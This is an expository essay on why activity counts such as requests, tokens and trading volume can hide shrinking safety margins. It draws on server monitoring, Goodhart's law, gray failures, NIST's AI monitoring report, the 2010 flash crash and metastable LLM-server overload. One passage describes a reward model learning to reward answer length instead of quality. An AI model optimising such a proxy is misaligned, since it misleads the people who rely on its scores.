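# Activity metrics as signs of health in deployed AI systems, and how automated activity can hide shrinking safety margins

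## What activity metrics measure and what they leave out

An activity metric counts what a system does or how much people use it. For a deployed AI system, the usual counts are requests answered, tokens processed (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), tasks completed and returning users. The people and companies that run these systems tend to treat rising counts as signs of health, often correctly. But a count can rise while the system delivers fewer correct results or uses up the reserve that keeps it from breaking down.

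Automated callers make request counts an even less reliable sign of usefulness. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, often without a person watching each step. One instruction to an agent can trigger many requests, and each adds to the count whether or not the person who gave the instruction gets anything useful.

### What operators watch

Most monitoring practice comes from ordinary web services. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter from the company's handbook on running large services, recommends four signals for teams that can measure only four. Latency is the time the service takes to answer a request. Traffic is the demand on the service, usually measured in requests per second. The error rate is the share of requests that fail. Saturation is how full the scarcest resource is, and operators commonly estimate it from utilisation,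 the fraction of processor time or memory in use.

Operators of AI systems also track additional signals. According to *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), commercial monitoring platforms now capture traces (step-by-step records of what an agent did), token costs, latencies, output quality as graded by a model or against a rubric, and increasingly each user's usage and feedback, such as thumbs-up ratings.

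Most of the metrics on this list are counts because counts are easy to collect. A server updates its counters each time it handles a request, so traffic and token figures take almost no work to collect and are available within seconds. Judging whether an answer was correct takes a person or a second model. Google engineers writing in ACM Queue (2018) acknowledge that metrics of actual user experience are not easy to build and may require changes to the service itself, but add that every team that made the effort was happy it did.

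Counts also track health much of the time. Google generally avoids clever monitoring rules but makes an exception for those that detect unexpected changes in end-user request rates, because they catch a simple, severe fault very quickly. A sudden fall in traffic is good evidence that something has broken, but a rise is much weaker evidence that things are going well, because it can have many causes. Even a fall needs explaining. *Adoption Telemetry* notes that when people abandon an agent, the platforms record only a drop in usage and don't connect it to the quality scores they also hold.

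### Throughput, goodput and safety margin

Suppose a server runs a language model and can finish 100 requests a second. It handles requests in the order they arrive, and callers stop waiting after two seconds. The server's throughput is the rate at which it processes work, whether or not anyone benefits. Its goodput is the rate at which it delivers, in time, correct and complete results to the people or programs that asked for them. A system's safety margin is how far it is from failing or doing harm. For a resource such as this server's computing power, that margin is its spare capacity.

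In this example, a server can handle 100 requests a second and callers give up after two seconds. At 60 requests a second, if all the answers are correct, throughput and goodput (the rate of correct replies that arrive in time) are both 60, and spare capacity is 40. When traffic grows to 95, the dashboard shows 58% growth and no errors, but spare capacity has shrunk to 5. If traffic then rises to 110, the queue grows by 10 requests each second. After 20 seconds it holds 200 requests, which take two seconds to clear, so every later reply arrives after the caller has left. Throughput is then 100, the highest the server has recorded, but goodput is zero.

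Real servers get there less tidily. Yanacek, in *Using load shedding to avoid overload*, reports from load tests at Amazon that latency climbs as utilisation rises and then reaches an inflection point, after which performance deteriorates fast. He also points out that a server records a late reply as a success while the caller records an error. (Yanacek uses "throughput" for the requests sent to the server, which would be 110 in the example, where the definition above counts the 100 it processes.)

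The safety margin depends on both the load and the limit, but throughput measures only the load. A server with a limit of 100 and a server with a limit of 1,000 can both have a throughput of 95. The limit also changes. Yanacek's examples include a bad software release that takes machines out of service and callers who switch to requests that use more resources. A shift from short prompts to long ones has the same effect on a language model. It is more useful to ask, as Google suggests, whether the service could handle double its present traffic, only 10% more, or less than it already gets. Utilisation is a better guide to this than throughput, but it is still a proxy metric, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Yanacek warns that servers that reject excess requests to protect themselves may be running much nearer their limit than their processor figures indicate.

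Human work has margins too. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, compares an overloaded system to a busy restaurant whose staff put off side work such as restocking the chips and salsa. They can keep serving meals for a while, but eventually the chips run out. A reviewer who approves three times as many code changes a day as last year has tripled in throughput, but the number of approvals doesn't measure the reviewer's margin, which is how carefully they still read. Brooker (2025), in *Good Performance for Bad Days*, complains that even specialists in performance evaluation focus on throughput and latency in good conditions and neglect behaviour under overload.

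### Targets and Goodhart's law

A metric can stop reflecting health because people start using it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces the later, better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

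*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that are often grouped under that name. Regressional Goodhart is the unavoidable one. A proxy equals the goal plus some error, so picking the highest score also picks a large error. If a team tries fifty versions of an assistant and keeps the one with the most completed tasks, that version's high score comes partly from being better and partly from luck.

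In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal under ordinary conditions but not at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed to measure. Similarly, as traffic to the server above increased, the number of callers who got an answer rose until traffic reached 100 requests a second, then fell.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises a proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this could happen with a reward model, a model that developers train to predict which answers people will prefer. If longer answers tend to be better because informative answers are longer, the reward model may learn to score length, and selecting answers by its score then yields longer answers that are no better. An operator who used token counts to measure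 usefulness would mistake the longer answers for an improvement.

Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. The usual example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. An employer that ranks staff by tokens used gives them a similar incentive to inflate the count.

How much harm does steering by a proxy do? It depends on the error. Majka and El-Mhamdi write M = G + ξ, where M is the metric, G the goal and ξ the discrepancy between them. They model optimisation as keeping only the cases where M exceeds a threshold m, and then raising m. If G and ξ are jointly normal and G varies more than ξ does, the expected goal among the surviving cases keeps growing:

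E[G | M > m] ≈ (a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

Here a is the variance of G, b is the variance of ξ, and c is their covariance. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, each extra point on the metric M still adds 0.8 points of G. Among the cases that survive selection, the correlation between M and G falls towards zero, so the metric no longer separates good from very good, but the selection has done no damage. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign.

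In another example, the goal follows an exponential distribution, so very large values are rare. The discrepancy between the metric and the goal is heavy-tailed, so it is occasionally enormous, and this tends to happen when the goal is small. As the threshold m on the metric rises, the expected goal falls towards zero in proportion to 1/m^(k−1), where k describes the shape of the tail. At k = 3, a threshold ten times higher leaves one hundredth of the expected goal. This effect, in which pushing the metric up drives the goal to its minimum, is called strong Goodhart.

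Majka and El-Mhamdi do not apply the mathematics to traffic counts, but those counts seem closer to the bad case. A runaway script can send a million requests in a day, far more than any person would, so the gap between requests and benefit probably has a heavy tail. Whether the largest surges also bring the least benefit depends on their causes, which commonly include failures.

### Failures that add to the count

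When a request times out, the caller usually sends it again, and the server's work on the first request is wasted. The amplification factor measures this extra work by dividing the units of work a system performs by the number of distinct requests that caused them.

Suppose each attempt fails with probability p and the calling software stops after four attempts. The average number of attempts per request is then 1 + p + p² + p³. This average rises from 1.02 at a 2% failure rate to 1.875 at 50%, so traffic grows by 84% even though the same people are making the same requests. Yanacek explains that layers increase this effect, because a request often passes through several services and each may retry independently. Three layers that each make up to three attempts can turn one request into 27 calls to the lowest layer. Enough extra traffic from retries can keep a system overloaded after the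 original cause has gone, a condition that engineers call a metastable failure.

Other failures add to activity counts. A user who gets a wrong answer rephrases the question and asks again. An agent whose code fails its tests writes another version. On a chart of tokens or messages, repeated attempts at one problem look the same as work on several problems.

Retries can distort error rates as well as traffic. *Meaningful Availability* (Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) describes a Gmail customer with more than 100,000 users whose success ratio (successful requests divided by all requests) dropped well below that of other customers. A few of those users had installed an outside application that copied their mailboxes. The application failed on large mailboxes and kept retrying without increasing the pause between attempts. Its failed requests lowered the ratio, although only a handful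 of people had any trouble and even they could still read their mail. During an outage, people often give up and stop sending requests, which makes the outage look smaller than it is.

### Dilution

An average over all requests mostly reflects the callers that send the most. If an assistant serves both people and automated callers, growth in automated traffic can keep the average steady while the service for people gets worse.

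| | Requests from people | Failed | Automated requests | Failed | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10,000 | 200 (2%) | 10,000 | 50 (0.5%) | 1.25% |
| After | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 190,000 | 950 (0.5%) | 0.975% |

Traffic is up tenfold and the overall error rate is down by more than a fifth, but requests from people now fail five times as often as before.

The overall rate is a weighted average, and the weight on people's requests has dropped from 50% to 5%. At that weight, their failure rate would have to reach 15.5% to bring the overall rate back to 1.25%. If every request from a person failed, the dashboard would show an error rate of about 5.5%. The number of failures rises from 250 to 1,950, but that is less than the tenfold increase an operator would expect if errors grew in step with traffic. Dilution requires only that a large group of requests fails less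 often than a small one. Automated requests need not be easier in general, and an agent's may well be harder than a person's.

Google has measured the bias in production. In one large user base that Hauer and colleagues examined, 99% of active users generated fewer than 100 events each over the period, and the remaining 1% generated 62% of all events, so the success ratio reflected the experience of that 1%. Hauer and colleagues found that the bias can make an incident look either much more or much less severe than it is, so an operator cannot correct for it by assuming the worst.

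Latency figures have the same problem. Google points out that in a service with an average response time of 100 milliseconds, 1% of requests can easily take five seconds. Yanacek describes a server that rejects 60% of its traffic very quickly, so its median latency looks excellent even if everyone it does serve waits far too long. Measuring the groups separately fixes the problem in all of these examples, if the operator knows which groups to separate and can tell them apart.

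### Gray failure

Breaking the data down differently doesn't help if the monitor never recorded the failure. In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) studied incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud and concluded that this problem lay behind most of them. They define a gray failure as a state in which at least one user of a system (a person or another program) observes that it is unhealthy while the system's own monitor observes that it is healthy. When the monitor detects a fault, people can soon start repairs, sometimes before the fault affects any user. A gray failure does damage because the monitor misses the fault, so nothing triggers a repair.

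The simplest example is a heartbeat, a regular signal that a program sends to show it is still running. If the part of the program that handles requests gets stuck while the part that sends heartbeats keeps working, the program passes every check even though it is serving no one. Huang and colleagues saw a similar problem in Azure, where virtual machines lost their network connections, in one case because of a faulty driver. The heartbeats travelled by an internal route that still worked, so the machines looked healthy until a customer complained.

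In another Azure incident, a gray failure used up a safety margin. A storage server was nearly full, but a bug in its reporting hid this from the program that decides where to write data, so the program kept sending it more. The server crashed, restarted, looked healthy again and received more data. After several rounds of this, the system retired the server and moved its load onto the remaining servers, which began to fill up and crash too. By the time both the monitor and the users had detected a problem, the failure had cascaded.

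Extra equipment can make matters worse, though operators usually think of it as margin. Suppose a request fans out to 50 servers through a network with 10 core switches, and one switch silently drops some of the data it carries. The chance that a request crosses the bad switch at least once is 1 − (9/10)^50, or 99.5%. Nearly every request is at risk of delay, even though all ten switches show as up.

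Language models give gray failure a new form, because a wrong answer arrives as quickly as a right one and with the same success code. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures, meaning failures that leave the automated indicators normal, in one personal-assistant system over eight weeks. In one of them, a logging bug saved an error page where the system expected news items. The model turned the error text into an analysis of a "crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and sent it to the user as a routine digest without any check failing. A person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the 22 failures. This figure can't be used to estimate how often automated checks work in general, because it comes from one system whose own operators classified the incidents, and Wu included only incidents that the checks had missed for a while.

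The standard remedy is a probe, a test request with a known right answer that the operator sends to the live system on a fixed schedule. Google holds that only end-to-end tests like this can detect a service that returns the wrong content. But Hauer and colleagues report that years of work at Google did not produce artificial requests that fully represent what real users do.

### Monitoring practice in NIST AI 800-4

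The most systematic account of how people monitor deployed AI systems is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as AI 800-4. It combines a literature review, which grew from 23 papers to 87, with three workshops held in April and May 2025 for federal staff, outside experts and members of NIST's AI Consortium. Rao and colleagues report over 250 participants in total, but the attendance they list for the three workshops (33, 26 and 157) adds up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, working from notes because nobody recorded the sessions.

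The sorting produced six categories of monitoring.

| Category | Question it addresses |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? |
| Operational | Is service consistent across the infrastructure? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output of high quality? |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and rules? |
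| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? |

Traffic, latency and utilisation belong mostly to operational monitoring, which drew one of the smaller shares of both the workshop comments and the literature. Practitioners may regard it as solved or may have neglected it, and the number of comments doesn't show which. The whole study has this limit because Rao and colleagues collected the difficulties that practitioners chose to raise, and did not measure how many operators have each difficulty or how often monitoring misses a failure.

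The shortage of ground truth, reference answers against which to judge a system's output, directly affects the choice of metrics. Participants complained that they lacked good ground-truth datasets, and the literature adds that correct labels for live traffic are often late, expensive or never available. Goodput includes only correct results, so an operator without ground truth cannot compute it and falls back on throughput. User ratings are a poor substitute. One participant observed that people mostly ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. Participants also asked how to set a baseline for normal performance and how large a deviation should trigger a response. They named Goodhart's law as another major obstacle, along with the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easy to get.

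The other difficulty is fragmented logging. An AI service typically runs across many machines, each with its own records, and participants found it hard to combine those records. Agents add to the difficulty because communication delays make it impossible to capture the state of all of them at one instant. Computing an amplification factor requires tracing every retry and sub-request back to the original request. An operator who cannot link the logs cannot do this, and so cannot tell whether ten requests came from ten people or from one person retrying.

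## The 2010 flash crash, when heavy trading hid a shortage of buyers

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly, in what became known as the flash crash. Trading was extremely heavy throughout, even though buyers had almost disappeared. People ordinarily take heavy trading as a sign that a market is working well.

The crash is unusually well measured because the exchange's records identify the account on each side of every trade. This let economists separate new buying and selling from trades in which a few firms passed the same contracts around. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the main report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010; revised in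 2014 and again for publication in 2017) examines the trades account by account.

### The market and its traders

The crash started in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date, and the E-mini settles in cash. Each contract was worth roughly $55,000 at the time. An investor who owns shares can sell E-minis as insurance, because the sale makes money if the market falls.

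Liquidity is the ease with which people can buy or sell without moving the price much. One measure is market depth, the quantity of orders waiting on the exchange at prices near the current one. If buyers have posted orders for 10,000 contracts close to the current price, someone can sell 500 and barely move it. If they have posted orders for only 300, a sale of 500 uses them up and pushes the price down until more buyers appear. Depth on the buying side therefore measures the market's spare capacity to absorb sales, whereas trading volume measures how much has changed hands over a given period.

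High-frequency traders are firms that use fast computers to make very large numbers of trades and hold each position only briefly. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues picked out the accounts that traded steadily through the day but never held much relative to what they traded, and labelled the 16 most active "High Frequency Traders" and the other 179 "Market Makers". On the three days before the crash, these two groups accounted for about 45% of all trading. But according to the 2017 version of *The Flash Crash*, their combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts on any of the four days studied, while the sale on 6 May was for 75,000.

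### The fall and the recovery

Investors were already nervous that day about European government debt. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of the official findings, buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion by early afternoon. The market had therefore lost more than half of its capacity to absorb selling before the large sale began.

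At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as insurance for shares it owned. The official report doesn't name the company, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This makes sense if volume tracks liquidity, since the program sells faster when the market is busy and slower when it is quiet. FOW notes that the company had made a sale at least this large within the previous year. That sale took five hours and involved some manual trading, whereas this one took about 20 minutes.

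High-frequency traders were among the first buyers and built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts overall. The program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, although the market had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier orders. The price fell about 3% in those minutes.

In the most extreme 14 seconds, from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, but together they bought only about 200 more than they sold. The official report calls this a "hot potato" effect, because the firms were rapidly buying contracts from each other and reselling them. Prices fell another 1.7% in about the same time.

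By 2:45:28, buyers had orders waiting for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. Since 2:32, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts and the price had fallen 5.1%. The exchange's safety system then paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its price before the fall.

Kirilenko and colleagues report that volume per minute during these 36 minutes was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. That multiple looks high because their other totals work out to about 29,000 contracts a minute during the crash and an average of 12,600 over the whole day. By either measure, volume rose steeply while depth collapsed.

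Volume was also high during the recovery, so an observer could not have used it to tell which way the market was going. The crash and the recovery differed in the balance between investors who wanted to keep what they bought and investors who wanted to get out. Kirilenko and colleagues call these groups fundamental buyers and fundamental sellers, and identify them by whether an account ended the day with a substantially larger or smaller position.

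| | Fall (13 minutes) | Recovery (23 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Net sales by fundamental sellers | 83,599 | 110,177 |
| Net purchases by fundamental buyers | 49,665 | 110,369 |
| Contracts left for others to hold | 33,934 | none |

During the fall, traders who move in and out of positions over the day took on most of the remaining 34,000 contracts. Many of these traders were probably buying E-minis and selling the matching shares, which passed the selling pressure on to the stock market. This table would have been a much better guide than volume, but nobody could have compiled it at the time because the categories depend on each account's holdings at the end of the day.

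### How a volume target can speed itself up

The sell program set its pace by trading volume, which its own sales could increase. Kyle argues in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that hot-potato trading, in which traders rapidly passed contracts back and forth, made the program sell faster and probably increased its temporary effect on the price.

A simple model illustrates the feedback. It is not an estimate of what happened on 6 May. Let S be the number of contracts the program sells in one minute, and V the volume that has nothing to do with the program. Suppose each contract it sells triggers k further trades as other firms pass the contract on. The program's sales in the next minute are then:

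S(next minute) = 0.09 × (V + (1 + k) × S)

Each contract sold in this minute therefore adds 0.09(1 + k) contracts to the next minute's sales. If that number is below 1, the additions shrink and sales settle at 0.09V / (1 − 0.09(1 + k)). If it is above 1, each addition is larger than the one before and sales grow without limit. The change comes where 1 + k equals 1/0.09, or about 11.1, so k is about 10. (In the terms used for servers, 1 + k is the amplification factor.)

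With 10,000 contracts a minute of unrelated volume, the model gives these figures:

| Further trades per contract sold (k) | Added sales next minute per contract sold now | Sales in the 13th minute | Level at which sales settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 990 | 990 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 1,960 | 1,960 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 6,700 | 9,000 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 11,000 | 90,000 |
| 11 | 1.08 | 19,300 | never |

The threshold matters less over 13 minutes than over a day. Even at k = 9, where the loop is stable, after 13 minutes the program is selling almost seven times as fast as it would if nobody resold its contracts. If the market had time to settle, it would trade 100,000 contracts a minute, of which only 10,000 would be unrelated to the program.

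The real value of k is hard to estimate. Kirilenko and colleagues found that total volume during the crash was 14 times the size of the sell program, but that ratio is not an estimate of 1 + k, because total volume includes trades that would have happened anyway and trades that other sellers set off. The model also leaves out falling prices, which attract some buyers and deter others. In reality, the program's sales could not have grown forever, because it had only 75,000 contracts to sell.

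### Disputes over the cause

The official report treats the sell program as the trigger, in a market that was already fragile. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, put more weight on the fragility. In *Crash Cart* (2010), he wrote that "there was no one culprit" and that sellers were struggling to find buyers before the program started.

Some of the trading figures support him. Fundamental sellers sold about 94,000 contracts during the fall, and the program accounted for 35,000 of them, a little over a third. The program kept running after the five-second pause, until 2:51. It must have sold most of its remaining 40,000 contracts in under six minutes, more than twice as fast as before, yet prices rose. Once buyers had returned, a large seller trading at that speed was not enough to crash the market. But the program produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position that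 year, and it may have contributed to the crash by using up the few buyers there were.

Eric Hunsader of Nanex, a market-data company, rejected the official explanation and told Euromoney's *Securities trading* that the mutual fund was a red herring. He blamed a trader who bought 3,000 of the fund's contracts and resold them all within 50 milliseconds, using up the buy orders at all ten price levels that the exchange displays. Nanex also argued that the fund's program never placed orders that would trade immediately against waiting ones. But later research by Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, which Kirilenko and colleagues cite in their 2017 version, found that half of the program's sell orders were market orders, which trade immediately at whatever price is available.

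#### The part played by high-frequency traders

Many people blamed high-frequency traders. Kirilenko and colleagues tested this by measuring, second by second, how the group's holdings changed as the price moved, both during the fall and on the three previous days. On those ordinary days, high-frequency traders bought about 32 more contracts in a second when the price rose by one tick (the smallest step, a quarter of an index point) than in a second when it stayed still. Market makers sold about 14 more. The pattern for high-frequency traders did not change significantly when prices collapsed on 6 May.

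Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in 2014 that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. They propose that when only 100 buy orders remain at a price level, the fastest firms see that the price is about to drop, sell into those last orders and immediately post new orders one step lower. The trading records fit this explanation. On the three ordinary days, high-frequency traders made 34% of the purchases that executed immediately against waiting orders, but 58% of such purchases among the last 100 contracts before a price rise. In a calm market, this only brings the price change forward by a few milliseconds. In a falling market, it removes buy orders faster and makes trading riskier for slower firms, which respond by holding less or leaving.

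The 2017 version, which is more cautious, reports the unchanged pattern but says that comparing holdings with prices can't establish causes, since each affects the other. The same pattern can also have different effects. Taking the last 100 orders at a price does little harm when thousands more are waiting just below, but much more when almost none are.

There are also reasons not to attribute everything to these 16 accounts. Their share of the day's volume was 29% on 6 May, down from 34% before. Kyle points out that their holdings were too small to have caused or prevented the crash. Nobody is likely to settle the matter by repeating the analysis, because the trading records are confidential and the CFTC closed them to academics after the first results appeared.

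#### The spoofing case

In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his family's home in west London, with spoofing. A spoofer places orders he intends to cancel before they trade, to mislead others about supply or demand. The authorities alleged that Sarao's large sell orders had contributed to the imbalance on 6 May. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to the time he had already served and a year of home confinement.

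The plea established that Sarao broke the law, but not that he caused the crash. The charges covered several years of similar trading, and almost all of those days passed without anything comparable. The case does show a weakness of depth as a measure of liquidity, because traders can cancel waiting orders at any moment and some of those orders are fake. Depth is still a better proxy for liquidity than volume is.

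### VPIN, a proposed warning signal

The regulators concluded that, especially in volatile periods, "high trading volume is not necessarily a reliable indicator of market liquidity". Within months, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010) proposed an alternative indicator in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’*. They argued that this measure, the volume-synchronized probability of informed trading (VPIN), had been rising for hours and days before the collapse.

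VPIN is meant to measure the toxicity of order flow. Market makers earn a small margin by buying from people who want to sell and selling to people who want to buy. They lose money when the other side knows something they don't, because they buy just before the price falls or sell just before it rises. Order flow is toxic when market makers are losing money this way, possibly without realising it. If they notice, they may leave, and the market loses its buyers.

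The idea builds on an older model in which a share of all orders comes from informed traders:

PIN = αμ / (αμ + 2ε)

Here α is the probability that news has occurred, μ is the rate at which informed traders send orders when it has, and ε is the rate at which uninformed buyers and uninformed sellers each send orders. If α is 40%, μ is 100 orders a minute and ε is 80 orders a minute, PIN is 40/200, or 20%. None of these inputs can be observed directly, and they are difficult to estimate in a fast market. VPIN replaces the estimates with a measure of how lopsided trading has been.

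Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, set out the calculation for the E-mini:

1. Divide the trading record into buckets of 40,000 contracts, each about a fiftieth of an average day's volume.
2. Within each bucket, group the trades by minute. If the price rose during a minute, count all of that minute's volume as buying. If it fell, count it all as selling. If it stayed the same, repeat the previous label.
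3. Take the difference between buying and selling, ignore the sign, and divide by the size of the bucket. The result is 0 for perfect balance and 1 if everything went one way.
4. Average the result over the last 50 buckets.

VPIN updates more often when trading is busy because it is calculated over buckets of volume instead of periods of time. Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara propose in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World* (2012) that regulators could watch VPIN and slow or halt trading before a breakdown. They also introduce a different way of labelling trades, splitting the volume in each interval between buying and selling according to how far the price moved.

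Andersen and Bondarenko found that the one-minute grouping in step 2 undermines the measure. In their example, a bucket of 1,000 contracts takes six minutes to fill. Three minutes count as buying (100, 200 and 200 contracts) and three as selling (300, 100 and 100), so the imbalance is 0. If the same trades happen twice as fast, they fit into three minutes, which count as 300 bought, 500 sold and 200 sold, and the imbalance is 0.4. If they happen six times as fast, they all fall into one minute with one label, and the imbalance is 1.

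The effect appears even if buying and selling are random. Chance alone gives an average imbalance of about 0.25 when a bucket holds ten equal groups of trades and 0.5 when it holds two. With one group, the imbalance is always 1. Faster trading therefore pushes VPIN up whether or not order flow has become more one-sided. Andersen and Bondarenko found that trading speed explained almost all of VPIN's systematic movement. When they grouped trades by a fixed number of contracts instead of by minute, higher readings went with lower volatility, the opposite of what a warning signal should show.

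On 6 May, VPIN rose from below 0.40 in early trading to about 0.53 just before the crash. But it had been higher than that on 26 earlier days since January 2008, so an alarm set at that level would have gone off about once a month. VPIN reached its record high only after the crash. The newer version of the measure had exceeded its own pre-crash level on 49 earlier days.

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014), in a rejoinder also titled *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, replied that Andersen and Bondarenko had attacked "a methodology we do not advocate" and an analysis that Easley and colleagues had never performed. They maintain that independent research, and even some of Andersen and Bondarenko's own results, show that VPIN works. Their objection about method has some merit, since both sides agree that how trades are labelled matters a great deal. It is weaker against Andersen and Bondarenko's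 tests of the newer version, which led to similar conclusions. Easley and colleagues disclosed in 2012 that they had applied for a patent on VPIN and had a financial interest in it.

Andersen and Bondarenko acknowledge that trading speed may itself respond to one-sided order flow, so a measure that follows speed could still contain useful information. They therefore tested whether VPIN improves predictions of volatility beyond those based on trading volume and the VIX, an index of expected volatility based on option prices, and found that it does not. Their evidence suggests that VPIN, which was designed to be a better signal than volume, mostly measures volume.

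### Trading pauses

A trading pause doesn't require anyone to predict a crash. The system that stopped E-mini trading at 2:45:28 acts when a chain of automatic sell orders is about to move the price beyond a set limit in one jump, which for the E-mini was six index points. During the five-second pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades could occur. The exchange then set a new starting price by auction, as it does each morning.

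The pause gave slower buyers time to post orders and briefly stopped the hot-potato trading. Kirilenko and colleagues recommended in 2014 that exchanges use such short pauses more, especially when orders become heavily one-sided. The timing on 6 May is good evidence that pauses help, since prices turned around within seconds. But it is a single case, and prices had fallen far enough by then to attract buyers anyway, so nobody can say how much of the recovery the pause caused.

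Individual firms can do harm by pausing their own trading, because selling continues with fewer buyers, whereas a pause by an exchange stops buyers and sellers together. As the crash spread to ordinary shares, many firms' trading systems shut down automatically because prices had moved so much. Staff then had to check whether the data were wrong, how much risk they were carrying and whether exchanges would later cancel trades. Some firms offered worse prices and others stopped buying altogether. Firms that usually filled small investors' orders themselves sent many of them to the exchanges instead, which added to the orders competing for the few buyers left. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, some at a penny a share or at $100,000. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed.

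US exchanges already had market-wide circuit breakers, which are similar to the automatic brakes in computing systems, but the fall on 6 May was too small to trigger them. In June 2010, exchanges began introducing a pause for individual shares, starting with those in the S&P 500. If a share's price moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes.

In 2013 they replaced this with a system called limit up-limit down, which prevents trades outside a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5% either way during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The market-wide rules also became stricter that year. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close now stops all US share trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes late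 in the day. A 13% fall does the same, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The S&P 500 was down more than 8% at its lowest point on 6 May 2010, so the present rules would have paused trading.

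## Overloaded language-model servers that stay busy and deliver little

Servers that run language models can enter a feedback loop like the one that may have sped up the sell program on 6 May 2010. When answers are late, callers retry, and the retries delay everyone's answers further. In one set of experiments from November 2026, a server in this state worked at 95% or more of its capacity for ten minutes, but none of the calls that arrived in that time ever got a complete answer.

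### How a model server handles a call

vLLM and SGLang are open-source engines, programs that run a language model and answer calls to it. An engine first puts a new call in a waiting queue. When it has room, it processes the whole prompt, which yields the first token of the answer. It then produces the remaining tokens one at a time while working on other calls in parallel. Engineers call these stages prefill and decode.

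While working on a call, the engine uses the memory of the graphics processor (GPU) to store intermediate results for every token so far. With prefix caching, it keeps these results after the call so that it can skip processing the opening text of a later prompt that starts the same way. When memory fills up, the engine discards the results that have gone unused the longest.

If the answer is still incomplete after a set time, the client (the program that made the call) closes the connection and sends the same call again. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, note that OpenAI's Python library retries twice by default.

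The engine may still be working on the first attempt when the retry arrives. If the engine is notified that the client has disconnected, it can abort that work. Otherwise, it finishes an answer that nobody will receive. A proxy (a program between the clients and the engine) can also connect the retry to the work already under way, so that the engine doesn't start again.

### Metastable failure

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "metastable failure" for outages that outlast their original cause. Engineers already knew these outages by many names, including retry storms and death spirals. A trigger, such as a traffic spike or a faulty update, overloads the system, and a sustaining effect, such as retries, keeps it overloaded.

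Below a certain load, a system always recovers once the trigger is gone. Above that load it is vulnerable, although it may run well for years. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. If a cache answers 90% of requests, the service can handle 3,000 a second. But if the cache fails, the database receives ten times the load it can handle. Its replies time out, so nothing refills the cache. Operators choose to run systems this way because it is much cheaper, but a chart of 3,000 successful requests a second does not show that losing the cache would overload the database.

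Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for such failures outside laboratories and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of them. Metastable failures caused at least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in the previous decade, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. Engineers most often ended the failures by shedding load, which means turning some requests away. The survey can't show how common these failures are, because companies publish reports mainly on severe outages and many reports give little detail.

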